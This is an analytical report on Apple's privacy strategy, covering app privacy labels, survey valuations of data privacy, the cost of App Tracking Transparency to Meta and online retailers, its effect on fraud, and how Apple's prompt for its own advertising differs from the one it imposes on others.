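*The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* (Bian, Ma and Tang, 2023) compares the iPhone and Android versions of 7,692 popular apps in the United States from January 2020 to August 2021. The two versions of an app usually do the same job and collect similar data, but only iPhone users saw Apple's privacy label. If a game goes out of fashion, both versions should lose downloads, so a fall in the iPhone version alone suggests a cause specific to iPhones. Developers had to publish a label when they next updated their app,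 so the labels appeared on different dates. This helped the researchers separate a label's effect from events that affected every iPhone app at once.

Among apps that published a label, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14% relative to the Android version, and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 15%. When Bian and colleagues repeated the analysis with false dates one or two years earlier, they found no effect. Downloads fell about 10 percentage points more for apps that disclosed tracking users across other companies' apps and sites than for apps that disclosed no such tracking, which showed no statistically clear loss.

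It is hard to credit the labels with the whole 14%, because Apple's ATT prompt came into force in April 2021, four months before the data end. The prompt made it harder for developers to aim advertisements at likely iPhone customers, which could also have reduced downloads on iPhones but not on Android. It probably did most harm to apps that track users, which also lost the most after the labels appeared. Bian and colleagues do not separate the two policies in their main results. The labels very likely had some effect, because the gap between the iPhone and Android versions opened as soon as a label appeared, and 300 to 500 apps a day were publishing labels in the two weeks after December 14, months before ATT. But the gap kept widening, and ATT may have caused some of the later loss.

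Huan Tang, who co-wrote the study, thinks it explains the privacy paradox. "It's not a paradox at all," she told Knowledge @ Wharton in *How mobile app data privacy concerns impact firm performance*. In her view, consumers don't know what data companies collect, and they protect themselves once they find out.

That is probably too strong. A 14% fall means that roughly 86 of every 100 expected downloads still went ahead. Some of those users may never have seen the label, which sits below the ratings and reviews on an app's page. Others may have read it and downloaded the app anyway, but download figures can't show how many did. Downloads also fell about 6 percentage points less for apps in the top tenth of their category by market share, which Bian and colleagues attribute to a lack of good substitutes. A user may understand exactly what a social network collects and dislike it, but still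 sign up because all her friends use it.

### How much is a piece of data worth?

Purchases show what people will pay for privacy only where someone sells it separately. Where no one does, economists ask people to choose between hypothetical products or contracts. In an example from the Technology Policy Institute's *Citizens Around the World Have Similar Data Privacy Preferences, At Least Relatively*, one of two options is a bank that pays the customer $2.00 a month and shares her data. From thousands of such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to an option's appeal. If, for example, hiding one's location adds 0.6 units of appeal and each dollar adds 0.5, hiding one's location is worth 0.6 / 0.5, or $1.20.

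For *The Value of Online Privacy*, Savage and Waldman (2013) surveyed 1,726 people in face-to-face interviews in seven American cities. The interviewers offered each person an existing smartphone app and five invented alternatives that did the same job but differed in price, advertising and the data they required. The average person would pay a one-time $4.05 per app to conceal their contacts list, $2.28 to conceal their browsing history, $1.75 to conceal their phone's identification number and $1.19 to conceal their location.

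Prince and Wallsten used online surveys in the United States, Germany and four Latin American countries to measure how much a company would have to pay people each month for permission to share their data. On average, people wanted $8.44 a month to share their bank balance, $7.56 to share a fingerprint, $1.82 to share their location and almost nothing to receive advertisements. Half of the participants first read a statement about the benefits of data sharing, but it made little difference to their answers.

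| What the person gives up | One-time payment per app to avoid it (Savage and Waldman) | Monthly payment Americans wanted to accept it (Prince and Wallsten) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of text messages | $3.58 | about $5 (Facebook) |
| Privacy of contacts | $4.05 | about $3.50 (Facebook) |
| Freedom from advertisements | $2.12 | $1.06 (smartphone) |
| Privacy of location | $1.19 | $1.20 (smartphone) |

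Prince and Wallsten call the two values for location "remarkably close" and take this as some support for their method. The values are less close than they look, because one is a one-time payment and the other is monthly. Over a year, $1.20 a month adds up to $14.40, about twelve times the one-time payment.

The two studies also differ in that Prince and Wallsten measure what people would demand to give up privacy, while the other measures what they would pay for it. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Prince and Wallsten suggest treating their figures as upper bounds. For Apple, the price people would pay is the better guide to attracting new customers, but the price they would demand may be more relevant to existing owners, who would be losing a protection they already have.

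Both studies found that people put a low value on location privacy, which Steve Jobs used in 2010 as an example of the danger of careless data collection. People also need little compensation for seeing advertisements. Customers are therefore unlikely to pay Apple to prevent the advertisements themselves, although they may still object to the tracking behind them. Apple seems to recognise this, since its commercials show strangers following people and selling their secrets rather than annoying them with advertisements.

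Averages can hide a minority who care a great deal about privacy. Savage and Waldman cite a 2012 study by Serge Egelman and colleagues in which about a quarter of 368 people would pay $1.50 more for an app that did not ask for their location or permission to record audio. A company that sells expensive phones to part of the market only needs enough of its own potential customers to care about privacy.

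The surveys also suggest another answer to the privacy paradox, which is that people may value their privacy as much as they say but value an app more. Savage and Waldman describe a typical app as free, with advertising, and requiring the user's location and phone identification number. They estimate that a user gives up things worth $5.06 to have it, so she may still download it if it is worth more than that to her. This defence of her choice works only if she knows what she is giving up, and the response to Apple's labels suggests that many users did not.

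How highly people value privacy in a survey doesn't reliably predict what they will do elsewhere. Germans wanted $15.43 a month to let a bank share their balance, about three times what Americans wanted. Yet Bian and colleagues found no strong reaction to Apple's labels in Germany, while in the United States and Canada, downloads fell by about 20% for the quarter of apps that collect the most data. They suggest that people in countries with strong privacy laws may already feel protected. The German figures were also high mainly for bank data, which most apps don't handle. A person can care a lot about one kind of data held by one company and hardly at all about another kind, so privacy doesn't have a single value that could be added to the price of a phone.

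### What people take from privacy advertisements

None of these studies tested Apple's marketing. For *What Do Privacy Advertisements Communicate to Consumers?* (2024), Shen, Alashwali and Cranor interviewed 24 people about privacy campaigns from five companies. Six people watched Apple's "Data Auction", six watched a Samsung commercial about controlling what apps can see, and six watched advertisements for the messaging service WhatsApp and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The other six played a game that Twitter released to explain its privacy policy.

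Some people saw two advertisements and responded to each, giving 30 responses in total. The campaign improved the person's impression of the company in 13 responses, left it unchanged in 12 and worsened it in 5. None of those five concerned Apple. Two came from people who disliked Twitter's game or found it sinister, and the other three came from people who doubted the claims of WhatsApp or DuckDuckGo. One viewer asked of DuckDuckGo, "well, how does it make money?" Tim Cook had encouraged people to ask this question in his 2014 letter, and Apple can answer it more easily than a free search engine can.

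All six people who saw "Data Auction" connected the auctioneer with the sale of personal data, though one thought the auctioneer might represent a phone company, which "could be Apple, or it could be Samsung". The commercial was better at showing people that a privacy control exists than at showing them how to use it. When Shen and colleagues asked the group to turn on the tracking control in an iPhone's settings, everyone found it eventually, but only two completed the task without help. The commercial shows the control as a pop-up rather than a page in the settings.

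A better impression rarely made people want to switch. Only two of the twelve responses from people who didn't already use the advertised product expressed interest in switching to it. One person would consider WhatsApp. The other would consider a Samsung phone, but the reason they gave was that it looked simple to set up. None of the people without iPhones who saw Apple's commercial said it made them consider buying one. Participants mentioned the trouble of moving contacts and photos and learning a new system, and some said their current phone already had similar privacy features.

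The campaigns did more for existing customers. In eight of the 18 responses from current users, people said the campaign encouraged them to keep using the product or to use it more. One iPhone owner saw Apple's advertising itself as a reason to trust the company, reasoning much as Klein and Leffler did. Even if Apple was not selling her data today, she said, "they're making a public commitment to be the data privacy brand".

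Six people per group are too few to measure how well any of these campaigns worked. Ten of the 24 participants were acquaintances of the first author or people those acquaintances had referred, and watching a commercial once in an interview is very different from seeing a campaign for years. The interviews are more useful for showing why people who like a company's privacy record may still not buy its products. Shen and colleagues conclude that privacy campaigns may work best for products that people can try without giving up what they already have, such as messaging apps. A chatbot subscription fits that description better than a phone does.

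### Does privacy sell iPhones?

None of this research estimates how much privacy adds to the price or sales of an iPhone, and the available figures aren't enough to calculate it. The Pittsburgh shoppers paid about 60 cents extra on products that cost about $15, a premium of 4%. On a $1,000 phone, that would be $40 if people think in percentages, or still 60 cents if they think in fixed sums. The experiment doesn't show which is right, because both products cost about the same.

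Multiplying out the app survey's results also gives about $40, but the match is a coincidence. Participants had 23 apps on average and would pay $1.75 per app to conceal their phone's identification number. Savage and Waldman asked about one app at a time, and someone who would pay $1.75 to protect her data from one app might not pay 23 times as much to protect it from all of them. ATT also controls access to an advertising identifier, not to every means of recognising a phone.

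An economist would ideally compare two iPhones that differed only in privacy, but Apple doesn't sell a cheaper, less private model. Customers buy the privacy features together with the camera, the design and compatibility with other Apple products. Apple also gives existing owners many of these features in free software updates, so there is no clear moment when people start paying for them.

The market shares of iPhones and Android phones provide indirect evidence. Bian and colleagues report that these shares remained stable during their study, which covered the arrival of both the labels and ATT. Apple's new privacy features evidently didn't cause a rapid shift to the iPhone. But most people keep a phone for several years, so the study ended too early to rule out a gradual effect. Privacy might also have kept some iPhone owners from switching to Android, and we couldn't tell that from a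 stable share.

Surveys that ask people why they bought their phones would help only a little. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority commissioned Accent's *Mobile Consumer Survey* (2025) on how people choose smartphones. The *Consumer survey questionnaire* drafted for it has respondents pick up to five important factors from a list that includes price, brand, camera and battery life. It lists privacy features separately from security features such as virus protection, a useful distinction because a buyer may want one without thinking about the other. But picking privacy as one of five factors doesn't show whether a buyer would have bought the same phone without it, or how much more she paid because of it.

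The difficulty of switching also makes it harder to tell why Apple's customers stay. One participant in the advertising study said she would stay with Apple because moving her iCloud calendars and everything else "would be a huge pain". That inconvenience would probably keep her with Apple for a while even if she learned that it had broken a privacy promise. The difficulty of switching makes it harder for Apple to win customers with privacy, but it also reduces what Apple would lose by breaking its privacy promises.

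## What did App Tracking Transparency do, and what did it cost other companies?

App Tracking Transparency (ATT) changed what other companies could do on phones that Apple had already sold, taking away data that advertisers had used to find customers and count sales. Apple's commercials, by contrast, cost its competitors money only if customers change phones. The cost of ATT fell mainly on Meta and on shops that advertised on Facebook and Instagram. It is less clear whether ATT also cost the developers of free apps money.

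### Linking an advertisement to a sale

In September 2012, Apple introduced the Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), which ATT later restricted (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining App Tracking Transparency*). The IDFA is a code that identifies a phone without naming its owner. Different companies' apps on the same phone could all read it, so two companies could compare codes and discover that they had dealt with the same phone. Apps had access by default, but owners could object through a setting called Limit Ad Tracking.

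*Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes two main uses of the IDFA. Advertising companies used it to see which apps a person used, which helped them decide what to advertise to her, and to learn which advertisements had worked. Suppose someone taps an advertisement for a Nike shoe on Facebook and buys the shoe in Nike's app. Nike sends Meta, Facebook's owner, a record of the purchase that includes the phone's IDFA. Meta matches the IDFA to a phone on which it showed the advertisement, and credits the advertisement with the sale.

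Meta could then use the sale to choose who saw the advertisement next. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* gives the example of a dog toy advertised on Instagram. If Meta knows who bought the toy, it can show the advertisement to other likely buyers. If it knows only who tapped on the advertisement, it may find more people who enjoy looking at dogs but don't own one. The seller also can no longer tell how much of its advertising budget produced sales.

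### What happens when a user refuses

Apple announced ATT in June 2020 and postponed it that September after developers and advertisers objected. It began enforcing ATT on April 26, 2021, with the release of iOS 14.5. Since then, an app has had to show a prompt requesting permission to "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites" before it can access the device's advertising identifier (IDFA). The prompt includes the developer's reason for wanting the data, and the user chooses between "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track".

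In *Explore App Tracking Transparency*, a video for developers, an Apple privacy engineer explains that an app can show the prompt only once unless the user deletes and reinstalls the app. Users can change their answer later in the phone's settings. They can also turn off all such requests, so that the prompt never appears and no app may track them. Apple is relaxing the once-only rule in part of Europe after a German antitrust case. *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt* (Mendes, 2026) describes the new prompt, and *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) reports that apps there may ask again a year after a refusal.

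When a user refuses, the phone gives the app a string of zeros instead of the IDFA. Every such phone gives the same zeros, so the code no longer distinguishes one phone from another. In the shoe example, Nike still knows it made a sale and Meta still knows it showed the advertisement, but they no longer share a code for matching their records.

Two companies might still try to match their users by email address, so Apple forbids developers to use any identifier for this purpose without the user's permission. This includes an email address that they have "hashed", or converted into a code that comes out the same for both companies. Apple bans fingerprinting even when the user has agreed to tracking. Fingerprinting means recognising a phone from a combination of details such as its settings and network connection. Developers also may not reward users for agreeing to tracking or withhold features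 from those who refuse.

When a user refuses tracking, the phone automatically gives the app a string of zeros in place of the device's advertising identifier (IDFA). Kollnig and colleagues (2022) describe this loss of access to the IDFA as the direct effect of a refusal. Apple has to enforce its other tracking rules by inspecting apps and threatening to remove them from its store, and some tracking continued by other means.

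Most people refused to let apps track them. Early reports put the opt-in rate between 11% and 15%, and Rijo cites research by Kraft and colleagues showing that the share of American iPhone users advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. Opt-in rates have since risen somewhat. These figures are weak evidence of how much people value privacy, because users lose nothing by refusing and apps aren't allowed to offer them anything for agreeing. They do show how much the old system depended on users doing nothing. Before ATT, apps could read a device's advertising identifier (IDFA) by default, and now they get only zeros until the user agrees.

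### What Apple means by "tracking"

Apple defines tracking as linking data from an app with data from "other companies' apps, websites, or offline properties" to target advertisements or measure their results. Tracking also includes giving users' data to a data broker, a company that trades in information about people it has no direct dealings with. Apple's *User Privacy and Data Use* adds some exceptions.

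| What Pal About does | Is it tracking? |
|---|---|
| Shows a user a breakfast ad because she searched for waffles in Pal About | No |
| Shows her a taco ad because of what she did in another app owned by the same company | No |
| Shows her an ad for an all-day breakfast restaurant because another company's delivery app revealed that she orders food at night | Yes |
| Sends her interest in waffles and her account identifier to a data broker | Yes, even if no ad results |
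| Combines its data with another company's on her phone, and sends out nothing that identifies her | No |
| Shares her data with a broker that uses it only to prevent fraud | No |

The definition depends on who owns the data, not on how much the data reveals. If Pal About bought the delivery company, it could apparently use the late-night orders for advertising without showing the prompt, even though it would know just as much about the user as before. Meta can likewise combine what people do on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Google can draw on its search engine, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other services, which gives it a much larger supply of data that ATT doesn't cover.

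There is a reasonable case for restricting data sharing between companies but not within one. Someone who searches for waffles in an app expects that app to know about it, but she may have no idea that a delivery company is passing on her orders. ATT addresses these hidden transfers but does little about a single company that learns a great deal about her, and it favours companies that own many popular services over those that own one.

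The definition also exempts Apple's own advertising. Apple says its advertising platform "does not track you" because it doesn't combine data from Apple's apps with data from third parties. That is correct under Apple's definition, but several European competition authorities have objected to the rule, which Apple writes and is partly exempt from.

### What Apple offers advertisers instead

In 2018, Apple launched SKAdNetwork, a system that lets advertisers measure which advertisements work without identifying the customer. When ATT arrived, SKAdNetwork became the only way to credit an advertisement with an app installation without the user's consent, according to the trade site PPC Land. A successor, AdAttributionKit, followed in March 2024.

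Apple's *Measuring ad performance with AdAttributionKit* explains the procedure. Suppose a user taps an advertisement for a game, goes to the game's App Store page, and installs it within 30 days. Between 24 and 48 hours after she first opens the game, the advertising company can receive a report, called a postback. The report carries Apple's cryptographic signature, so nobody can fake an installation. It identifies the game and the campaign but not the user or her phone. It may also include which app displayed the advertisement and what she did in the game, such as finishing the tutorial or buying something.

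The report includes the optional details only when enough people have responded to the same advertisement. Apple's *Using AdAttributionKit to measure app ad performance* calls this crowd anonymity. If only one person installed a game after seeing a particular advertisement, a detailed report would describe that person. The report is also delayed, because an advertising company that received it immediately could compare the arrival time with its own records and guess whose phone it described.

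An advertiser can learn that a campaign produced 500 installations but not which 500 people installed the app, so it can't ask Meta to find others like them. Small advertisers get the least information, since fewer responses mean less detailed reports. The reports on app installations are also of little use to a shop that sells shoes on its own website. Apple's separate tool for advertisements that lead to websites also limits the data it reports, to protect customers' privacy.

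Meta devised its own substitute. According to Aridor and colleagues, it began to give advertisers "modeled" conversions for users who had refused tracking. These are Meta's estimates, rather than counts, of how many purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted took place.

### Meta's $10 billion forecast

In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, predicted that Apple's changes would cost the company "on the order of $10 billion" that year. Carpenter (2022), in *Meta’s brutal earnings report helps explain its metaverse shift*, compares this with Meta's 2021 advertising revenue of about $115 billion. The predicted loss was nearly 9% of that amount. Advertising supplied 97% of Meta's revenue, so the company had little other income to offset the loss.

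Meta's widely known $10 billion figure was a forecast. Nobody could measure the loss directly, because that would require knowing what Meta would have earned in 2022 if Apple had left the IDFA alone. Meta had some reason to blame Apple for disappointing results. But it was also telling its own investors that another company could take away a large part of its income, which companies don't do lightly.

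Meta's shares were down 25% by the middle of the next day. ATT explains only part of that fall, because Meta had also reported its first loss of users, missed analysts' profit forecasts, and revealed that it was spending heavily on virtual reality. Carpenter connects that spending with Apple. Mark Zuckerberg had worried for nearly a decade about depending on phones that Apple and Google controlled, and he hoped virtual reality would give Meta its own platform.

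### Did Meta's advertisements stop working?

Aridor and colleagues studied the effect on advertisers, using records from 2,220 firms that advertised on Meta, Google or TikTok. They found that about six weeks after ATT began, when Apple started urging users to install the new software, the cost of each sale that Meta could attribute to an advertisement jumped by about 25%. It ended up about 50% higher. But this measure would rise both if advertisements produced fewer sales and if Meta could detect fewer of the sales they produced.

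To separate the two, the researchers compared campaigns by the same advertiser. In some, the advertiser asked Meta to find people who would buy something on the advertiser's website or app, and Meta needed outside data to do this well. In others, the advertiser asked only for people who would click on the ad. Meta can observe a click on its own service, so ATT did not affect the data those campaigns relied on. If some other change had made all of Meta's ads less appealing in 2021, both kinds of campaign should have done worse.

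The researchers then compared both kinds of campaign by clicks, which Meta could count as accurately after ATT as before. Before ATT, the click-through rate was about 1.4%, meaning that about 14 of every 1,000 displays led to a click. Afterwards, the campaigns that depended on outside data lost about 5 of those 14 clicks relative to the campaigns that didn't. The version published in *Management Science* reports the same result, a 37% fall.

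This is strong evidence that the targeting itself got worse, because the two kinds of campaign had followed similar trends before ATT and diverged soon after it. But the comparison covers only the advertisements most exposed to ATT, so the 37% doesn't apply to all of Meta's advertising. It also doesn't mean that sales fell by 37%, because it measures clicks rather than purchases.

An earlier experiment with access to Meta's internal systems had a similar result. Aridor and colleagues cite Wernerfelt and colleagues (2022), who found that removing outside data from ad targeting raised the median cost of gaining a customer by 37%. This matches the earlier 37% figure only by coincidence, because that one measures clicks. The experiment probably overstates ATT's effect, because its alternative campaigns were designed only to get clicks, while after ATT Meta could still use its remaining data to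 try to find buyers.

The privacy rule applied to every company, but advertisers responded by moving some of their spending from Meta to Google, another very large collector of personal data. Google gained about 5 percentage points of the spending in these records at Meta's expense, and TikTok gained nothing. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that Google was protected because it could still track people on its many services.

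### The shops that relied on Meta

To measure the effect on sales, Aridor and colleagues studied 1,801 online retailers in fields such as fashion, electronics and cosmetics. They divided the retailers into two halves by the share of revenue that came from visitors who arrived through Facebook or Instagram in the year before ATT. They then compared how revenue changed in the more dependent and less dependent halves, from a year before ATT to 18 months after it.

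In the published study, revenue at the more dependent firms fell by 8% to 40% relative to the others, depending on the method. The losses were concentrated among smaller firms. The June 2024 draft reported a single headline figure of 39%, which is near the top of the published range.

Because the study compares shops with others that depended less on Meta advertising, it can show a decline for a shop whose revenue never fell. If two shops each take in $100,000 a month, and the less dependent one grows to $120,000 while the other stays at $100,000, the second shop's revenue is about 17% lower than if it had kept up with the first. This would appear in the study as a 17% decline. The comparison can also overstate the harm to shops as a whole. If a customer who would have bought a coat from a shop on Instagram buys it from a less dependent shop instead, the sale has only moved between shops,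 but the gap between them grows by both the loss and the gain. The comparison can also understate the harm, because the less dependent shops used some Meta advertising too and may have lost a little revenue themselves.

The upper end of the range is hard to believe for another reason. In the June 2024 draft, visitors from Facebook and Instagram accounted for only 4% of revenue at the average retailer before ATT, and 1% at the median retailer. A firm can't easily lose 40% of its revenue through a channel that brings in so little. The 4% is an undercount, since each sale is attributed to the last site the customer came from. Someone who sees a coat on Instagram and searches for it on Google the next day is counted as coming from Google. But Meta's real contribution would have to be many times the recorded figure to explain a 40% loss, so the lower estimates seem more plausible.

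Two other findings support the claim that ATT did some damage. The researchers found similar results when they grouped retailers by the share of their revenue that came from Apple devices instead of by their dependence on Meta, although the two methods classified 42% of the firms differently. Sales records from a separate group of 222 shops also showed that the decline came mainly from new customers. A shop can email its existing customers, but it needs advertising to find new ones, and the IDFA had made finding them cheaper.

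Small shops probably suffered most because they relied more on Meta and had fewer alternatives. A large retailer has a familiar name and can pay for television advertising or shelf space, while a new company selling one unusual product may have depended on Meta to find the few people who wanted it. Those potential customers lose too, but revenue studies can't measure the loss from products people never discovered or companies nobody founded.

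### How Meta recovered

Meta's advertising business is now much larger than it was in 2021. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Advertising accounted for $63.06 billion of this, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), so Meta earned more than half as much from advertising in that quarter as in all of 2021.

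The growth came from a 10% increase over the previous year in the number of advertisements Meta showed and a 14% increase in their average price. The price increase is better evidence of a recovery, because Meta could show more advertisements just by crowding its pages, but advertisers would be unlikely to keep paying more for ones that didn't work. Meta attributes the growth to the AI systems that recommend content and choose advertisements. This fits the history of ATT, since a system that predicts well from what people do on Facebook and Instagram needs less data about what they do elsewhere.

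Operating profit fell by 37% in the same quarter, but Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes this to legal settlements and spending on AI. Nothing in the results suggests that ATT still holds Meta back much. They don't prove that Meta has recovered everything it lost, because it might be earning even more if it could still see what most iPhone users buy. Meta's growth also doesn't help a shop that closed in 2022.

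### Why the App Store didn't shrink

Advertising companies had also predicted that ATT would badly damage the market for apps. Many free apps make money by selling advertising space, which is worth less if advertisers can't tell who is looking at it. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023, revised June 2026) tested this prediction in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* by comparing all the apps in Apple's App Store with those in Google Play, the main Android app store, over the 18 months around April 2021.

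Researchers concluded that the app market remained stable after Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT). The number of apps on the App Store dipped, because developers released fewer new apps rather than withdrawing old ones, but it soon recovered. Developers used slightly less ready-made software for displaying ads and slightly more for handling payments and logins. Users' ratings, a rough guide to quality, hardly changed. Apps released after ATT did better than earlier ones, perhaps because their developers had planned for the new rule from the start.

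The results for new apps are a little less reassuring than this summary. In slides that Cheyre and colleagues presented in March 2026, releases of new apps on the App Store after ATT were on average about 16% lower than expected from Google Play, and withdrawals were about 7% higher. The researchers treat an effect as economically trivial if it is below 0.3 on a standard scale that compares it with the normal variation in the data. The fall in new apps is above that threshold, at 0.38, and the rise in withdrawals is just below it, at 0.299. Their case for stability therefore depends on timing. New releases fell sharply when ATT arrived but recovered within weeks, which looks more like developers adjusting to a new rule than abandoning the iPhone.

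Reinhold Kesler, an economist in Düsseldorf, used data on more than 580,000 apps to study whether developers started charging for their apps when advertising paid less. An early version of Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* found a small move towards paid apps and in-app payments, and suggested that larger effects might appear later. Kesler published a revised version with four years of evidence in July 2026. PPC Land reported that the shift to paid apps never happened and that apps collected more data instead.

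More data collection is compatible with ATT, which restricts the linking of data between companies but doesn't limit what an app may gather about its own users. A developer that can no longer get data about its users from other companies has more reason to record what they do in its app. This explanation is likely but unproven, and an app that collects more data doesn't necessarily do anything harmful with it.

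### How the losses and the stability fit together

The shops in Aridor and colleagues' study buy advertising, while most of the apps that Cheyre and colleagues counted either sell advertising space or have nothing to do with advertising. A small clothing company can therefore lose sales without any app leaving the App Store. Much of the money such companies used to spend on Meta went to Google, which also pays apps to display advertisements, so some developers may have kept much of their income even as Meta lost some of its income.

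The number of apps is also a poor guide to how much their developers earn. Keeping an app in the store costs little, so a developer whose advertising income had halved might leave it there and take another job. A count of apps also gives a rarely used flashlight app the same weight as a game with millions of players. Cheyre and colleagues acknowledge that they don't observe developers' profits, advertising revenue or the effect on advertisers, which is where other researchers found the damage.

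Their evidence does contain a hint of lost business, which an app can suffer without leaving the store. After ATT, existing apps received fewer new ratings, a count the researchers use as a rough measure of downloads. ATT may also explain part of the 14% fall in iPhone downloads that followed Apple's privacy labels.

The remaining differences between these findings come from timing. Wehner made his forecast about nine months after ATT began, before Meta had rebuilt its advertising systems. Cheyre and colleagues' data stop at about the same time, so they show that developers survived the first shock but provide little evidence about later years. Kesler's revised study covers those years and finds no great change in how apps charge. Critics correctly predicted that ATT would cost some companies a lot of money, but free apps did not disappear from the iPhone as they had expected.

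### Did users gain anything?

When users refuse tracking, fewer companies combine records about them, which some value for its own sake. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) looked for a more concrete benefit, a reduction in fraud. Each company that receives someone's data may leak or sell it, and criminals can use personal details to take over people's accounts or deceive them more convincingly. If ATT reduced the number of companies receiving the data, it might also have reduced fraud.

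The researchers could not observe who had refused tracking, so they compared ZIP codes. They used phone location data to estimate what share of smartphone users in each ZIP code had iPhones before ATT. Then they counted complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that handles disputes between people and their banks. If ATT protected iPhone owners, complaints should have fallen more in ZIP codes with a higher share of iPhone users.

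In the August 2025 revision of the study, a district with a 10-percentage-point higher share of iPhone users had 6.1% fewer complaints after ATT than otherwise expected. Only 83% of iPhone users had refused tracking, so the researchers divide 6.1 by 0.83 to estimate that complaints fall by 7.3% if another 10% of consumers refuse tracking. They also calculate that ATT saved American consumers about $274 million a year in fraud losses.

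iPhone owners tend to live in different places from Android owners, and such places might have had less fraud after 2021 for other reasons. The researchers found no sign that complaints in the two kinds of district were already moving apart before ATT. Complaints about identity theft and stolen accounts fell, while complaints about mortgages and student loans, which don't depend on stolen data, hardly changed. This is the most convincing of their checks, because a general improvement in iPhone-owning districts should have reduced both.

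Bian, Pagel and colleagues also found that banks with popular consumer apps reported fewer data breaches after ATT. On 38 forums of the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals trade, discussion of Apple devices fell sharply, and the prices of financial and phone data rose, as one would expect if such data had become scarcer. They admit that evidence from these markets isn't definitive.

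The study's comparison of ATT with a 2017 repeal of US privacy rules is weaker than it first appears. The rules would have made internet providers ask permission before using sensitive customer data. After the repeal, fraud rose in areas where providers had poor data practices, which the study presents as the reverse of ATT. But the rules had never taken effect, so the repeal removed no existing protection. It could have increased fraud only if providers had been holding back because they expected the rules to take effect.

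The size of the main estimate is also somewhat doubtful. If each additional 10 percentage points of iPhone users reduces complaints by 6.1%, a district where half of smartphone users have iPhones should have about 27% fewer complaints than it would without ATT. That is a large effect for one permission prompt. The $274 million figure is more modest, at about 2% of the $12.5 billion in fraud losses that Americans reported in 2024. Complaints in a broader federal database, which includes many kinds of fraud that don't require stolen data, also fell by less than those to the CFPB. ATT probably reduced fraud, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

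Comparing the $274 million fraud estimate with Meta's $10 billion doesn't show whether ATT did more harm than good. Meta's figure is lost revenue worldwide, much of which stayed with advertisers or went to Google. The fraud estimate covers only the United States and leaves out every other reason for wanting privacy. Apple's customers also couldn't easily notice the benefit, since people rarely learn of a fraud that didn't happen.

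## Did Apple hold itself to the rule it set for others?

A privacy rule such as App Tracking Transparency (ATT) can protect users and still favour the company that wrote it. Apple sells personalised advertising in the App Store and some of its other apps, so it competes for advertisers' money with companies that must follow its rule. European competition authorities have spent several years examining whether Apple treats its own advertising more leniently than other companies'.

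### Two prompts side by side

Apple requires other companies' apps to show its ATT prompt, but it shows a separate Personalized Ads prompt before using data from its own services to choose ads in its own apps. *ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compares the two prompts. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, made a similar comparison, which PPC Land (2026) describes in detail.

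| | ATT prompt for other companies' apps | Apple's prompt for its own advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the practice | "Track" | "Personalized ads" |
| Presentation | A warning hand symbol | Positive language about the benefits of agreeing |
| More prominent choice | Refusing | Agreeing |
| Room to explain the benefits | One or two sentences from the developer | More space, which Apple fills itself |
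| In use since | April 2021 | September 2021 |

All the differences in wording and layout work in Apple's favour. "Tracking" suggests a stranger following someone, which is how Apple's commercials portray it, while "personalized" suggests a service. Some developers found that the ATT prompt left so little room for explanation that they showed users a screen of their own first.

The dates in the table are harder to defend than the wording. When ATT began, Apple's own personalised advertising was on by default, and Apple didn't start asking users about it until about five months later. Until then, Apple relied on users not opting out, as other companies had before ATT.

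In December 2022, the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Apple €8 million for using identifiers to personalise App Store advertisements on phones running iOS 14.6 without first obtaining French users' consent. The CNIL was applying French law, and Apple hadn't broken its own rule, ATT, which covers only the linking of data between companies. But the fine was awkward for a company that had defined privacy as asking people first, and it came from a privacy regulator rather than a competitor.

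### How much does the wording matter?

Baviskar and colleagues tested the two styles of prompt on 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and the United Kingdom. The polling company YouGov showed each person a request from a company they had heard of, such as Facebook, Nike, Walmart or Apple. The researchers randomized the company and, separately, the style, which was either the ATT prompt that Apple imposes on other companies or Apple's own friendlier version. Some people therefore saw a request from Apple in the ATT style.

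When people saw the ATT style, 13% said they would agree, compared with 25% when they saw the style of Apple's own prompt. There were about 5,500 people in each group, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The effect was about the same for social networks, news, delivery and consumer brands. It was larger, at 15.1 percentage points, among people who said they liked personalised advertisements, who presumably had the most to lose from refusing by mistake.

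The ATT style also misled some people about what they were agreeing to. It raised by 9.2 percentage points the share who thought the company would get access to their location. Agreeing to tracking doesn't give an app access to location, which requires a separate permission on iPhones.

Two of the five researchers, Iffat Chowdhury and Daniel Deisenroth, work for Meta and have a financial interest in it. Another, Daniel Sokol, previously consulted for Meta. The researchers state that Meta did not fund the study. Given what ATT cost Meta, its employees had good reason to look for faults in the prompt. Their affiliation probably influenced the choice of question more than the result, because random assignment makes a simple comparison of two percentages hard to bias.

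The experiment is also limited because people were answering a survey, not deciding what a real app could do on their own phones. Their 13% is reassuringly close to the earliest reported opt-in rates on real phones, but those rates have since risen. PPC Land cites an industry average of 38% for early 2026 from the measurement company Adjust, though different companies' figures may not be directly comparable.

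The experiment also had no neutral prompt, so it shows that Apple's two styles lead to different answers but not which answer well-informed people would give. The ATT style may frighten people who would be content to share their data, or the style Apple uses for itself may persuade people who would rather not. Apple could also argue that linking data between companies is more intrusive than using data it already has, and so deserves a stronger warning.

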